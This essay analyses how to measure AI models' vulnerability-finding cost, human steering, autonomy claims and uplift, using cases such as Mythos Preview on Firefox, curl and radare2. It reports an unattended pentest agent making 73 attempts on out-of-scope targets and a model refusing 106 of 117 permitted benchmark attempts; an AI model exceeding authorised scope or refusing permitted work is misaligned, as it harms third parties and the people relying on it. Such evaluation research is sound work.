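Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite clearly has the lowest run cost per known flaw, and three of the four cheapest models are small. When the cost of checking candidates is included, GPT-5.4 moves from fourth place to first because it produced so few of them, and GPT-5.4 mini falls well behind Opus 4.6.

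The checking figures are too high for Hacktron's product, which removes duplicates and validates findings automatically before a person sees them. Some of the other candidates may also be real flaws. But the calculation shows the number of candidates can matter far more than the price of the model. Hacktron measured only recall at this stage, and it says larger models are more accurate at validating complex findings.

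Flash Lite is the best evidence for Hacktron's argument, because it found both flaws more reliably than most of the large models and produced about as many candidates as Opus. But it may have had an advantage, since Hacktron's developers often use Flash while writing and testing their prompts.

The case for GPT-5.4 nano is weaker. Hacktron estimates that 20 runs would have almost a 90% chance of finding Flaw A, which is correct if the chance per run is 10%. That 10% comes from a single success in ten runs, and the data are compatible with anything from 0.3% to 45%. At the lower end, 20 runs would find the flaw only 5% of the time. Twenty runs would cost $56, less than one run of Opus, but would produce about 1,560 candidates before duplicates are removed. Haiku missed Flaw A in all ten runs, so there is no evidence that more runs would help.

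Hacktron sells the pipeline it tested. It limits its claim to ordinary web applications and accepts that browsers and operating-system kernels may need larger models.

### The $50 OpenBSD run

In Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, the cost of finding a 27-year-old flaw depends heavily on which runs are counted. Carlini and colleagues say the run that found it cost under $50, but note that this figure makes sense only with hindsight. A buyer who wanted that flaw would also have had to pay for the failed runs, which brought the total to just under $20,000.

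The $20,000 of runs also produced several dozen other findings. If there were between 24 and 60, the runs cost an average of about $330 to $830 per finding, before anyone had checked them. This average is a reasonable guide to what a similar search might produce, but not to the cost of finding a flaw as serious as the best one.

Anthropic assigned agents to different files, so most of the thousand runs were not searching the file that contained the flaw. The result therefore also doesn't mean that each run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it. Suppose five runs examined the right file and one succeeded. Someone who already knew which file to search would then expect to need about five runs, costing perhaps $250, to find the flaw. A replication that starts from the vulnerable file can therefore cost very little, but this doesn't show that the original search could have cost so little.

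A full account of a result's cost would include searches of other projects that found nothing serious. If a team spends $20,000 searching each of ten projects and publishes only the one impressive result, that result cost closer to $200,000.

### What to hold equal

Models need to be compared on a common budget, and the choice of budget can decide which one wins. Giving each model the same number of runs favours the one that does the most work in each attempt, usually at the highest price. The Decoder reports that 123 runs of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, a test of browser exploitation, cost roughly $3,075, about a twelfth of what Mythos Preview cost. Mythos Preview scored higher, but at equal cost GPT-5.5 would get about twelve times as many attempts. The Decoder suggests that more computing could close the gap, but that depends on whether GPT-5.5 ever succeeds on the harder exploits.

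Comparing models at *equal tokens* favors one that reaches the answer in less text, even if each token is expensive. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that, in tests on vulnerable websites, Mythos Preview was far ahead of other models for a given number of output tokens. Its lead over GPT-5.5 was smaller when Ziegler counted the scripts each agent ran. When he compared estimated running costs, Mythos Preview was no longer the best, and giving another model more time produced better accuracy for less money. Ziegler works for XBOW, which sells penetration tests using several models, so this conclusion suits its business.

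Token counts can also mislead when comparing two ways of using the same model. Heelan's smaller input was about 27,000 tokens and his larger one about 100,000. With the smaller input, the success rate was eight times higher per run and about thirty times higher per input token. But the larger input covered all the command handlers, and searching them one at a time would take many runs with the smaller input.

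Comparing systems at *equal dollars* suits a team with a fixed budget. Higher spending does not reliably buy better results. In Snyk's VulnBench, for instance, one model cost 35 times as much as another and matched fewer flaws. Dollar comparisons go out of date when providers change their prices, so testers should also publish token counts so that readers can recalculate the cost.

*Equal hours* matter to an attacker trying to exploit a flaw before others patch it, or to a developer waiting for a review. Time and money can favour different systems. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, gave agents ten tasks that involved finding a crash in a C or C++ program from a given entry point. They tested plain agents and agents with various efficiency tools, such as Revelio, which suggests likely vulnerabilities, and PAgent, which reports which parts of the code an input reaches:

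| Agent | Model | Tasks solved | Total time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with Revelio | GPT-5.5 | 10 of 10 | 50 min | $24.75 |
| Codex with PAgent | GPT-5.5 | 10 of 10 | 3 h 41 min | $17.00 |
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10 of 10 | 1 h 56 min | $8.58 |
| EnIGMA | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 of 10 | 10 h 50 min | $21.06 |

Codex with Revelio was the fastest of these and OpenCode was the cheapest. EnIGMA used the same model as OpenCode but cost more than twice as much and solved half as many tasks. Lu, Chen and colleagues ran each combination only once per task, so small differences in time or cost could easily be due to chance.

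### Plotting results against spending

*CT0* (2026), a paper on a model built for security work, argues that a score reported without a budget on the Cybench hacking puzzles reflects the budget as much as the model. The best solution is to plot the results at every level of spending instead of choosing one.

This doesn't have to take many extra runs. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes replaying finished runs under simulated limits. A task counts as solved at a given limit only if the original run solved it using no more than that many tokens. The same method works for dollar limits. It can't show what would have happened above the original limit, and an agent that knew its limit was lower might have worked differently.

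*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) used this method on Cybench. With a limit of $2.10 per attempt, DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 86.4% of the challenges and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 76.2%. The replay showed that DeepSeek would have solved 76.1% with a limit of only $0.80, nearly matching Opus's score at $2.10. Raising DeepSeek's limit from $0.80 to $2.10 brought diminishing returns, since each additional solved challenge cost about $4.60, compared with an average of $1.03 per solved challenge at the lower limit.

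A single cost-per-success figure would hide this and can be badly misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest in the study, at $0.42 per solved challenge. But it refused 106 of 117 attempts, which cost almost nothing, and solved only 9.4% of the challenges.

For vulnerability finding, the horizontal axis should show total spending, including failed runs and the cost of checking reports, which Kassianik and colleagues leave out. The vertical axis should show the number of distinct, confirmed new vulnerabilities or, on a benchmark, the share of known ones found. Each model needs several series of runs to show how much the results vary. If the curves for two models cross, the cheaper model may be better for a team with $300 to spend and the more expensive one for a team with $30,000.

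## Accounting for human steering

People do more in a search than check its reports. They pick the software, prepare the run and sometimes talk an agent out of giving up. *Steering* is any human choice that shapes a run or its results, and its contribution is a difference like the others:

E(person's help & W) − E(no help & W)

Here W is the model, the harness and the budget. This difference is hard to measure because human help takes many forms, and some don't appear in the agent's logs.

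### Where people enter a hunt

| Step | Example | Do later runs benefit? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Picking FreeBSD over a less important system | Only runs on the same target |
| Building the test environment | Installing the software with a debugger and a crash detector | Yes, if they use the same environment |
| Writing prompts | Asking for a vulnerability, or describing a suspicion | Yes for general instructions, no for hints about one flaw |
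| Redirecting a stuck run | Telling the agent to leave a dead end | No, unless someone turns the advice into a rule |
| Discarding bad reports | Rejecting behaviour that the manual already describes | No, each report needs its own decision |
| Proving impact | Working out what an attacker could gain from a crash | Rarely |
| Deciding what to publish | Presenting the best two of twenty successes | No |

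The last column affects both where to credit human work and how to count the time it took. Work that later runs reuse becomes part of the harness or playbook, so it makes sense to credit it there and divide the time across the runs that use it. Forty hours of preparation, for example, comes to 2.4 minutes per run over a thousand runs. Help that serves only a single run has to be repeated for the next one, so its full time counts toward each run.

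Some human work falls between one-off steering and a reusable method. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) describes how XBOW built a complete attack on the Chrome browser in six days. People split the work into parallel campaigns with narrower goals instead of asking one agent to do everything. They made that plan for one project, but the team can split up its next project in the same way. The team's first Chrome submission had taken two months, and what people learned then may have helped them work faster this time.

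### A log of 1,131 interventions

The simplest way to measure help during a run is to record every instance of it. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 40 people with penetration-testing experience eight hours each to attack identical copies of a test network. They matched the participants in pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly chose which member of each pair could use an AI agent (Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash). Only the network's outer zone was reachable from outside, so participants had to break into it before they could reach the internal machines.

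The 20 people with the agent intervened 1,131 times, or about once every eight or nine minutes each. Two experts classified each intervention by its purpose, and some had more than one:

| Purpose | Interventions | Agent then changed or widened its line of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Steer (say what to do next) | 544 | 45% |
| Constrain (restrict or stop something) | 243 | 46% |
| Inform (supply information) | 196 | 26% |
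| Approve (accept a proposed action) | 193 | 16% |
| Check (ask for information or verification) | 146 | 18% |
| Correct (point out an error) | 40 | 20% |

Counting interventions is a poor way to measure how much a person helped, because about two thirds of them left the agent on the path it was already following. A single message can matter more than dozens of approvals. One participant noticed that the agent had stalled on one web application and sent it back to another, which the agent then used to reach the internal network. More than half of the interventions were replies to the agent, often choosing between options it had proposed, so the ideas behind them can't be credited entirely to the person.

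A log also leaves out help that people could have given but didn't. Two participants' agents told them that no promising attacks were left. One participant believed this and stopped, while the other asked for a broader search, and the agent then got into the internal network.

*Human minutes per confirmed finding* adds up the time people spend and divides it by the results:

(share of set-up + time with the agent + time checking) / confirmed findings

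The participants with the agent spent 160 hours and produced 306 accepted findings, or 31 minutes per finding. Those without it took 86 minutes per finding. Both figures exclude set-up and the experts' checking, but the 31 minutes include time spent waiting for the agent. The experts checked 411 candidate findings from the assisted group, roughly three times the 139 from the other group, though the number of candidates per accepted finding was similar (1.3 and 1.2).

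### Running it again with nobody there

A log records what people did, but finding out what would have happened without them requires an unattended rerun from the same environment, prompt and budget.

Yu and colleagues ran their agent unattended once. It made 22 valid findings, more than the average of 15.3 for people using the same agent, so human help does not seem to have raised the number of findings. However, none of the 22 was on an internal machine, while 13 of the 20 people with the agent reached one. The agent kept working on the application that the participant in the example above had abandoned.

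Yu and colleagues conclude that deeper penetration remains difficult without human involvement in their setting. Their single unattended run is weak evidence for this, because 7 of the 20 people using the agent also failed to get inside. If the people contributed nothing, an unattended run would still fail 35% of the time. Five failures in five runs would be much more convincing, because the probability of that under the same assumption is about 0.5%.

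The evidence that the agent helped participants is stronger. Only 3 of the 20 without it reached an internal machine, and the difference is statistically significant regardless of how the results were distributed across the pairs (p is at most about 0.02).

People who steer an agent can affect how often it goes out of scope, as well as what it finds. The unattended agent made 73 attempts on targets outside the authorised scope. Most people using the agent kept the number lower, but for four of them it was more than 80 each. A person in the loop may therefore make a search safer or just approve whatever the agent suggests.

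### Scripted nudges and blind reviewers

Live help is hard to reproduce because advice varies from person to person. A tester can avoid this problem by writing the permitted messages in advance and setting when each will be sent.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) describes a test of ARTEMIS, a harness the researchers built, on a university network of about 8,000 machines. For four flaws that the agent had missed, they gave it hints at five levels of detail, with a time limit at each level. The least detailed hint named only the machine. The agent found all four flaws at least once. The weakest hint that works is a rough measure of how much help the agent needs, and another team can repeat the test with a different model.

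Those hints supplied information, like the ones placed in prompts. A script can also include messages that supply none, such as "continue with the same target", sent whenever a run stops early. If encouragement alone is enough, the harness can send these messages automatically, without a person.

People also affect the results when they judge reports. A reviewer who expects the expensive model to be right may give its vague reports the benefit of the doubt, so reviewers should not know which system or person produced a report. Removing the name may not be enough, since models have recognisable writing styles. Yu and colleagues split the reports into findings in a standard form, which should help hide the style. Two experts then rated the severity of 128 findings independently and agreed on 115. Agreement between independent ratings shows that the scale is consistent, but if both experts know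 the source, they can share a bias.

### A week of cryptography

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) discloses an unusual amount about what people did. It describes two attacks, developed by Mythos Preview, that target the mathematics of cryptography rather than software errors. One weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme under consideration as a US standard. The other improves on earlier attacks against a version of the AES cipher reduced from 10 rounds of scrambling to 7. Neither affects systems in use. Each cost roughly $100,000 in model usage.

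One researcher worked with Mythos Preview on HAWK for about a week. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the relevant branch of cryptography. Anthropic describes the researcher's input as mostly "project management", such as advice on how to track ideas and which software libraries to use to check calculations. The model reviewed the literature, found the weakness and built a program to test it.

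For AES, a researcher built a harness in which the model could propose and test ideas. In the first runs, the model concluded that there was nothing to find. The researcher replied that models tend to think the task is impossible and need a lot of prompting. The model then rewrote the harness to require original ideas, and made some progress on a 6-round version. The researcher next asked why it wasn't attacking 7 rounds.

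Anthropic says it gave the model "just three substantive prompts" over the following three days. It told the model to look for new attacks, not to switch ciphers, and to ignore easy results. The key idea came three days after the last of these prompts.

None of these messages contains any cryptography, so they are weak evidence that the researcher contributed to the solution. But the earliest runs had stopped without a result, which suggests that the model needed outside prompting to keep working. The count of three also leaves out two earlier messages, one that set the target and one that led to the new harness. The new harness is reusable, so running it several times without further messages would show whether the last three were necessary.

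Most of the human effort on the AES result came after the discovery, so a log that ended there would omit it. Anthropic's researchers spent several hundred hours writing the paper and learning enough cryptography to check the result. At $100 an hour, 300 hours would add $30,000 to the cost. HAWK was much easier to check because the attack runs from start to finish on a computer.

### Two Windows flaws

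John McIntosh, who has more than 15 years' experience in vulnerability research, recorded every AI interaction in a hunt for flaws in Windows. In *To the Frontier and Back Again* (2026), a post for the security company Umbriel, he reports that Claude Code with Opus 4.8 went from an empty directory to a first confirmed flaw in 76 minutes, but that the hunt still required some human involvement.

Setting up the environment took about an hour of that, and reading the decompiled code (machine code translated back into a readable form) took only 13 minutes. A second hunt in the same environment could skip most of the set-up. The measured time also ended when the agents had confirmed the flaw by reading the code, before anyone had a working demonstration. The hunt found two flaws that other researchers had also found, and Microsoft has since patched both.

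McIntosh then repeated the hunt with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. GLM found a flaw unaided, most of the others needed a nudge, and most of the models also built a working demonstration. These results are encouraging for people without access to the most expensive models, but McIntosh already knew the answer. A nudge from someone who knows the answer can range from "keep going" to a pointer to the right function, and even well-timed encouragement signals to the model that it is on the right track. GLM's unaided result is therefore the strongest part of the comparison.

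### What early users had to do

Companies and open-source projects that tried Mythos Preview in spring 2026 reported less dramatic experiences. In May, Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, received a report on curl's 176,000 lines of code from a scan run by someone else with access to the model. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, one was an ordinary bug and three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described.

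The word "confirmed" referred only to checks made before the report reached curl. The scan is described in the report's methods note as "hand-driven analysis" in which AI agents read files in parallel, so even the first part of the work may have involved a person. The report's other bugs, about twenty, were well explained, with hardly any false positives. Curl was also a hard target because other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes.

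Other early users found the model useful but didn't trust it to work alone. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reports a false-positive rate of about 30% at the security company Palo Alto Networks. The rate fell as the company adapted the model to its own systems. At XBOW, ten experts tried Mythos Preview. One thought it came closer to "just go and find something" than any earlier model, but Ziegler concluded that it needed precise prompts, an explicit description of the attacker to guard against, and a way to validate its findings. The model overstated the practical importance of some flaws and rejected some real ones because the evidence did not formally meet its criteria.

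These companies sell security expertise, so it is unsurprising that they consider it essential. More importantly, none of them reports results from the same search with and without an expert. Their accounts are good evidence that people had work to do, but they can't show how many findings depended on that work.

By November, some of that work had moved to the recipients. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg describes an automated email from an Anthropic scanning service that reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl. The maintainers spent days sorting through them. They accepted 5 as vulnerabilities and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and 3 not to be bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described. Curl had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability, so it might have accepted more earlier in the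 year. Still, if Anthropic counted only its own staff's time, it would miss most of the human work on these reports.

### Which steps were autonomous?

In April, Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quoted a friend of his in cybersecurity who complained that the role humans had played "isn't clear". But Carlini and colleagues had defined "fully autonomously" to mean that no human took part in discovering or exploiting the FreeBSD flaw after the initial request. That is a strong claim, but it covers only discovery and exploitation, not the steps before and after them.

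Other teams divide the work between people and the model differently. In Netskope's *When Mythos Owns The Loop* (2026), the model had to decide what to inspect, prove each flaw against a real system and have a second copy of itself verify the proof. This covers more steps than the FreeBSD claim because it includes checking. But Netskope, a security company, still chose the targets, all its own products.

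| Claim | What the system did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD flaw, "fully autonomously" | Ranked the files, found the flaw, wrote the exploit | Chose FreeBSD, built the harness, wrote the prompts, handled disclosure |
| Known Linux flaws, "completely autonomously" | Picked 40 flaws from a list, wrote exploits for more than half | Supplied the list of 100, spent several days checking and writing up, chose two to publish |
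| AES attack, "fully autonomously" | Proposed and tested ideas, rewrote the harness, developed the attack | Built the first harness, set the target, sent at least five messages, checked the result |
| Netskope, "own the loop" | Chose what to inspect, proved the flaws, verified the proofs | Chose the products |
| ARTEMIS, "fully autonomous" | Searched the network, filtered its own reports | Set the limits, watched throughout and could stop the run |

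Anthropic's cryptography post shows how loosely people use the word "autonomous". It describes the two results together as "mostly" autonomous, the work on HAWK as "semi-autonomous", and the discovery of the AES attack as both "fully" and "almost entirely" autonomous. Each description is defensible for some set of steps. A clearer report would list the steps and state whether a human or the model performed each one.

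*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of automated research, presents a five-level scale that separates doing the work from validating it. At the third level, "Human-Verified, AI-Executed", AI carries out substantial parts of the research but people decide whether to accept the result. The AES attack fits this level well, although the scale does not reflect how little the researchers intervened during the search.

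Discarding reports can make a system look far more accurate than it is. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out that nobody can tell whether Anthropic's published examples are representative without the false-alarm rate of the unfiltered output. Reviewers later checked some findings and found high accuracy, but this only partly settles the question. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, the checked findings were probably not a random sample, and nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the other 21,119. If people or filters sent the most promising candidates for review first, the accuracy figure partly measures how well they chose.

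### Experts and novices

One objection to this accounting is that people normally use these tools with expert steering. Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with experience of penetration testing, mostly in China. Of the 159 who used language models for it, 87% said some human intervention was still necessary. Even among the 60 who mainly gave the model a whole goal, 46 had to intervene. A test that forbids all help would underestimate what such people can do. It would also underestimate skilled attackers, who already understand how attacks work, as Lee Klarich of Palo Alto Networks told Axios.

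The objection is right about experts, because the relevant result for a security company or a government hacking team is what its own staff achieve with the model. But that result is weak evidence of what a novice could achieve, since a novice may not know which software is worth attacking, when an agent has stopped too soon, or whether a confidently worded report is wrong.

There is some evidence that novices need less of this knowledge than they used to. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. Forescout, a security company, says that Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities without complex prompts, which would let inexperienced attackers use the models this way. Neither group tested ordinary novices. Engineers at an AI company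 are skilled with computers and with the model, and Carlini and colleagues don't say how many such attempts failed. Forescout's researchers found their new flaws in a program they had already analysed by hand.

How much expertise a novice needs probably depends on how easy the result is to check. Someone who couldn't have written a working exploit can still see that it works, and the HAWK researcher also benefited from having a result that was easy to check. A novice can't as easily tell whether a report of a subtle logic flaw is correct. Even curl's maintainers needed hours to sort out five reports about code they knew well.

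The direct way to find out how much the operator's expertise matters is to test novices. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared four groups: novices with AI, novices without it, experts, and the models alone. A version for vulnerability finding could give all four the same software, time and budget, with no help from experienced colleagues. If novices with the agent did no better than the agent alone, their steering would have added nothing. If they did worse, for example by accepting the agent's output that there was nothing left to try, the gap between them and experts using the same agent would show how much expertise still matters.

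## What published discoveries show about uplift

*Uplift* is how much more someone can do with a given system than with the best alternative they already had. In Northcott's notation, it is

E(new system & W) − E(best alternative & W)

where W is the person, the target and the budget. A discovery announcement usually gives only the first term. If a new model finds 300 flaws in a program where an older model would have found 280 for the same money, the headline number is 300 and the uplift is 20.

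The first term can also change for reasons unrelated to the system. Doubling the spending on a search usually raises the count, as does choosing a large program that few people have examined. Attention has a similar effect. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, wrote in late May that curl was receiving security reports at twice the 2025 rate, or more than one a day. He says the surge began around March, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, so that model can't have caused all of it.

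Delays in review and reporting also affect the counts. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models find. On 2 November it listed 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, most of them without that outside review, and developers had patched 629. The findings had led to 230 CVE records. An announcement could truthfully use any of these numbers, and the largest is 165 times the smallest. Anthropic says human review limits the pace, so the counts for later stages partly depend on how many reviewers were available. The dashboard also combines results from several Claude models, so none of the totals is for Mythos Preview alone.

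The same programme's figures were much lower in spring. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the figures for 22 May, when Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities and knew of 97 patches. Many of the patches since then probably fix flaws that the models had found by May.

### Firefox before and after

Firefox is the most prominent case. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) includes a chart of the security fixes that the browser's developers shipped each month, and Willison (2026), in a link post of the same title, gives the values:

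| Period | Security fixes | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, monthly average | 21.5 | |
| January 2026 | 25 | |
| February 2026 | 61 | Flaws that Anthropic's team had found with Opus 4.6 |
| March 2026 | 76 | Mozilla's own harness, at first with Opus 4.6 |
| April 2026 | 423 | Mythos Preview in Mozilla's harness |

(Mozilla doesn't give exact dates for these changes, so the last column is approximate.)

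In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin uses roughly these numbers for a before-and-after comparison. He credits the harness and Opus 4.6 with the rise from about 25 fixes a month to about 65 in February and March, and Mythos Preview with most of the April rise. He concludes that the harness and the model both look like "large independent factors".

Using the exact values, February and March averaged 68.5 fixes a month. The first step therefore added 43.5 fixes a month to January's 25, and the second added 354.5. The first step accounts for 11% of the total rise in fixes, but 36% of the growth on a logarithmic scale, because the count grew 2.7-fold and then 6.2-fold. The choice of scale matters as much here as it did for the grids of models and harnesses.

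Mozilla's own breakdown of April's 423 fixes corrects part of Wiblin's estimate:

| Source | Fixes |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other models in the same harness | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other techniques | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Mythos Preview found all 271 bugs, plus about 37 for other releases, which makes about 308. Wiblin mistakenly attributes the 37 to other methods and subtracts them from the 271.

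The last two rows of the breakdown total about 78 fixes, none of which came from Mozilla's AI harness. That is 3.6 times the 2025 average for all sources. Some outside reporters probably used their own AI tools, but Firefox would have had a record April even without Mozilla's harness or Mythos Preview. Comparing April with 2025 therefore exaggerates what the two added.

The first step isn't purely a harness effect either. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* credits 22 CVEs, fixed by the time of Firefox 148, to work that Anthropic's team did with Claude. Mozilla built its own harness only after fixing the first of those reports. If all 22 fixes shipped in February, they account for more than half of that month's rise over the 2025 average. The rest of the step reflects both a new model and a new harness, because Mozilla had not been running an older model at scale. Its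 earlier experiments with GPT-4 and Sonnet 3.5 had produced too many false positives to be practical.

The April step combines even more changes. Mozilla's engineers had watched the early runs in a terminal and adjusted the prompts, then spread the search over many virtual machines and kept revising the system with the developers who received the bugs. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. An extra month of tuning, more machines and more people writing patches would have raised the count even with Opus 4.6 still doing the searching. Mozilla publishes neither the number of runs nor their cost, so outsiders can't estimate by how much. The chart also counts fixes by the month they shipped, so some of the bugs that Firefox 150 fixed in April may have been found in March.

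April's results come close to a model comparison, since Mythos Preview led to about 308 fixes and the other models in the same harness led to about 37. But Mozilla probably gave most of its runs to the new model, in which case the eightfold difference partly reflects the number of attempts. The difference may also understate the new model's advantage, because the older models had searched some of the code first and could find the easier bugs. Mozilla attributes the change mainly to better models and better techniques for using them, but does not say how much each contributed.

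Opus 4.6 may also be the wrong baseline. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla's announcement that an early version of Mythos Preview found the 271. Epoch AI reports that an early version was very close to GPT-5.5 on cyber benchmarks, and that the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. It is unclear whether Mozilla used the same early version, and those benchmarks mostly measure exploitation rather than discovery. If it did, a generally available model might have found many of the same bugs, and the uplift over the best alternative would be much smaller than the jump from March to April suggests.

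### curl and radare2

Sceptics usually cite curl as the counterexample, because the May scan found only one low-severity flaw in it. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that the earlier AI tools, from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI, had probably found a dozen or more flaws that became CVEs. He saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than those tools. He also noted that the first tools had easier bugs to find.

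In one respect, this is a better test of uplift than Firefox. Anything a search finds after other tools have finished is something they missed, so the count roughly measures what the search added. In May it added one minor flaw, but that result comes from a single scan, and Stenberg doesn't give its budget.

Mythos Preview's scan of curl produced a low count in May, but later reports showed that many flaws remained. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) reports that curl's June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, more than any earlier release. AISLE had found six of them, including one that dated from 2001. If all 18 were present in the code that Mythos Preview scanned, the scan found one of the 18. Stenberg reports that by November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026.

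In August the tools ran in the opposite order. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) quotes Stenberg's post of 24 August, which said that Mythos couldn't find any more problems in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE then sent 29 reports, and within days curl's maintainers had accepted six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Fort calls the comparison unusually clean because the zero result was public before AISLE had its own.

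That is good evidence that AISLE's system found flaws that the others had missed. It is much weaker evidence for Fort's view that the system matters more than the model, because he doesn't name AISLE's models or give the number of runs or the cost. AISLE could have run a strong model many times. Running the tools in turn also favours the last one, because the comparison counts the flaws the earlier tools missed but not the earlier finds that the last tool would have missed. A fairer test would give both systems the same version of curl and compare their complete lists of findings.

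radare2, a toolkit for analysing compiled programs, had a very different result after an earlier AI search. Its maintainer, pancake (2026), in *Myths in R2Land*, had early access to OpenAI's Daybreak and fixed all the bugs it found. In October he signed up for the Anthropic scanning service that curl joined later that month. Two weeks later he received 372 reports with working reproducers, and he spotted no false positives among them.

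He concludes that Mythos found far more than Daybreak had. But months had passed, and the two services differed in more than their models. He gives "a lot of credit" to Anthropic's private harness, which builds the program with AddressSanitizer, runs it and verifies each finding. He also thinks that a prompt he wrote with GPT-6.1 helped the scanner reach obscure parts of the code. The 372 reports are strong evidence that the newer service added something, but they don't show which part of it made the difference.

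Much of the eightfold difference in reports between radare2 and curl comes from their size. Curl has about 185,000 lines of code, and radare2 has over a million. Anthropic's service reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl, or 0.24 per thousand lines, compared with at most 0.37 in radare2, so the difference per line is about 1.5-fold. The two projects may also distinguish bugs from vulnerabilities differently. Curl's maintainers classed most of the 45 as ordinary bugs, and a working reproducer would not have settled whether a radare2 report was a bug or a vulnerability either.

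### What earlier searches change

A simple formula shows how much an earlier search can affect a count:

new finds = N × (1 − s) × r

N is the number of flaws the code had originally, s is the share that earlier searches removed, and r is the share of the remaining flaws that the new search finds. Suppose the same tool searches two projects and finds half of the remaining flaws in each (the numbers are invented):

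| | Small, heavily searched project | Large, lightly searched project |
|---|---|---|
| Original flaws | 100 | 1,000 |
| Removed by earlier searches | 90 | 200 |
| Remaining | 10 | 800 |
| **New finds** | **5** | **400** |

The tool is equally effective in both projects, but one announcement would contain 80 times as many flaws as the other. In practice the gap could be wider, because earlier searches tend to remove the easy flaws and leave the hard ones, which lowers r.

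A low count after heavy searching can mean that few flaws remain, that the tool can't find the remaining ones, or that the search was too short. Curl's June release makes the first explanation implausible for the May scan, but doesn't distinguish between the other two.

A high count of new flaws is more informative in code that an earlier tool has already searched than in untouched code, because it shows that the earlier search left many behind. But the earlier tool may have stopped because its budget ran out. If its last hundred runs were still finding new flaws, another hundred might have found many of those later credited to the newer tool. The later finds are much better evidence of uplift if the earlier tool's last hundred runs found nothing new.

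### Serious CVEs at 21 organisations

Combining CVE counts from many organisations reduces the influence of any one project's size and history. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity CVEs of 21 notable organisations that used Mythos Preview through Anthropic's programme for defenders. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch expected the increase to continue, because CVE records often appear some time after a discovery.

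Epoch nevertheless judged the gain in discovery unclear, because earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if given the extra money that arrived alongside Mythos Preview. Benchmarks couldn't settle the matter either, since every public test of finding vulnerabilities in source code was already too easy for the best models. Epoch had harder benchmarks for exploits, where it found a clear gain. It thinks the model's practical advantage in discovery lies more in fewer false positives and better judgement of severity, which save reviewers' time.

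This caution seems right, and the lack of a comparison group is another reason for it. All 21 organisations had access to the model. If serious CVEs had also tripled by May at similar organisations without access, something other than Mythos Preview would explain most of the increase.

However, Epoch relies too heavily on curl. It interpreted the May scan as suggesting that earlier AI tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found. One scan can't establish that, and curl's record release later in June shows how much a single scan can miss. Epoch also counts four false positives in the scan, one more than Stenberg does.

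CVEs are an inconsistent unit as well. Mozilla grouped 316 internally discovered bugs in Firefox 150 under three CVEs, so an organisation that records its fixes this way could fix hundreds of bugs and add only a few CVEs to the total. The choice of unit can also change which month ranks highest. According to Anthropic, the 22 vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 found in February were more than anyone had reported in any single month of 2025. But Mozilla's chart shows 31 security fixes in April 2025, probably because it counts individual bugs.

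### Defenders, skilled attackers and novices

Nearly all of this evidence concerns defenders, and it indicates that AI substantially increases how many bugs they find and how quickly they find them. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying that it had seen no bugs that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. However, people could not have found so many of them so quickly.

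Finding a flaw helps a defender only once someone fixes it. In four days, pancake fixed about 200 of the radare2 flaws with the help of Opus 5.5 and a DeepSeek model, so AI speeds up fixing too. But he often had to rework the patches that came with the reports, because they treated a symptom or missed similar bugs nearby. At curl, Stenberg was spending almost all his time on incoming reports by late May. A better discovery tool adds little for a team that already has more reports than it can handle, unless the reports are also quicker to check and fix.

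The alternative also improves over time. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that Mythos 5 was available in Claude Security. For that product's customers, the next model's uplift is what it adds beyond Mythos 5, and comparing it with Opus 4.6 would exaggerate the gain.

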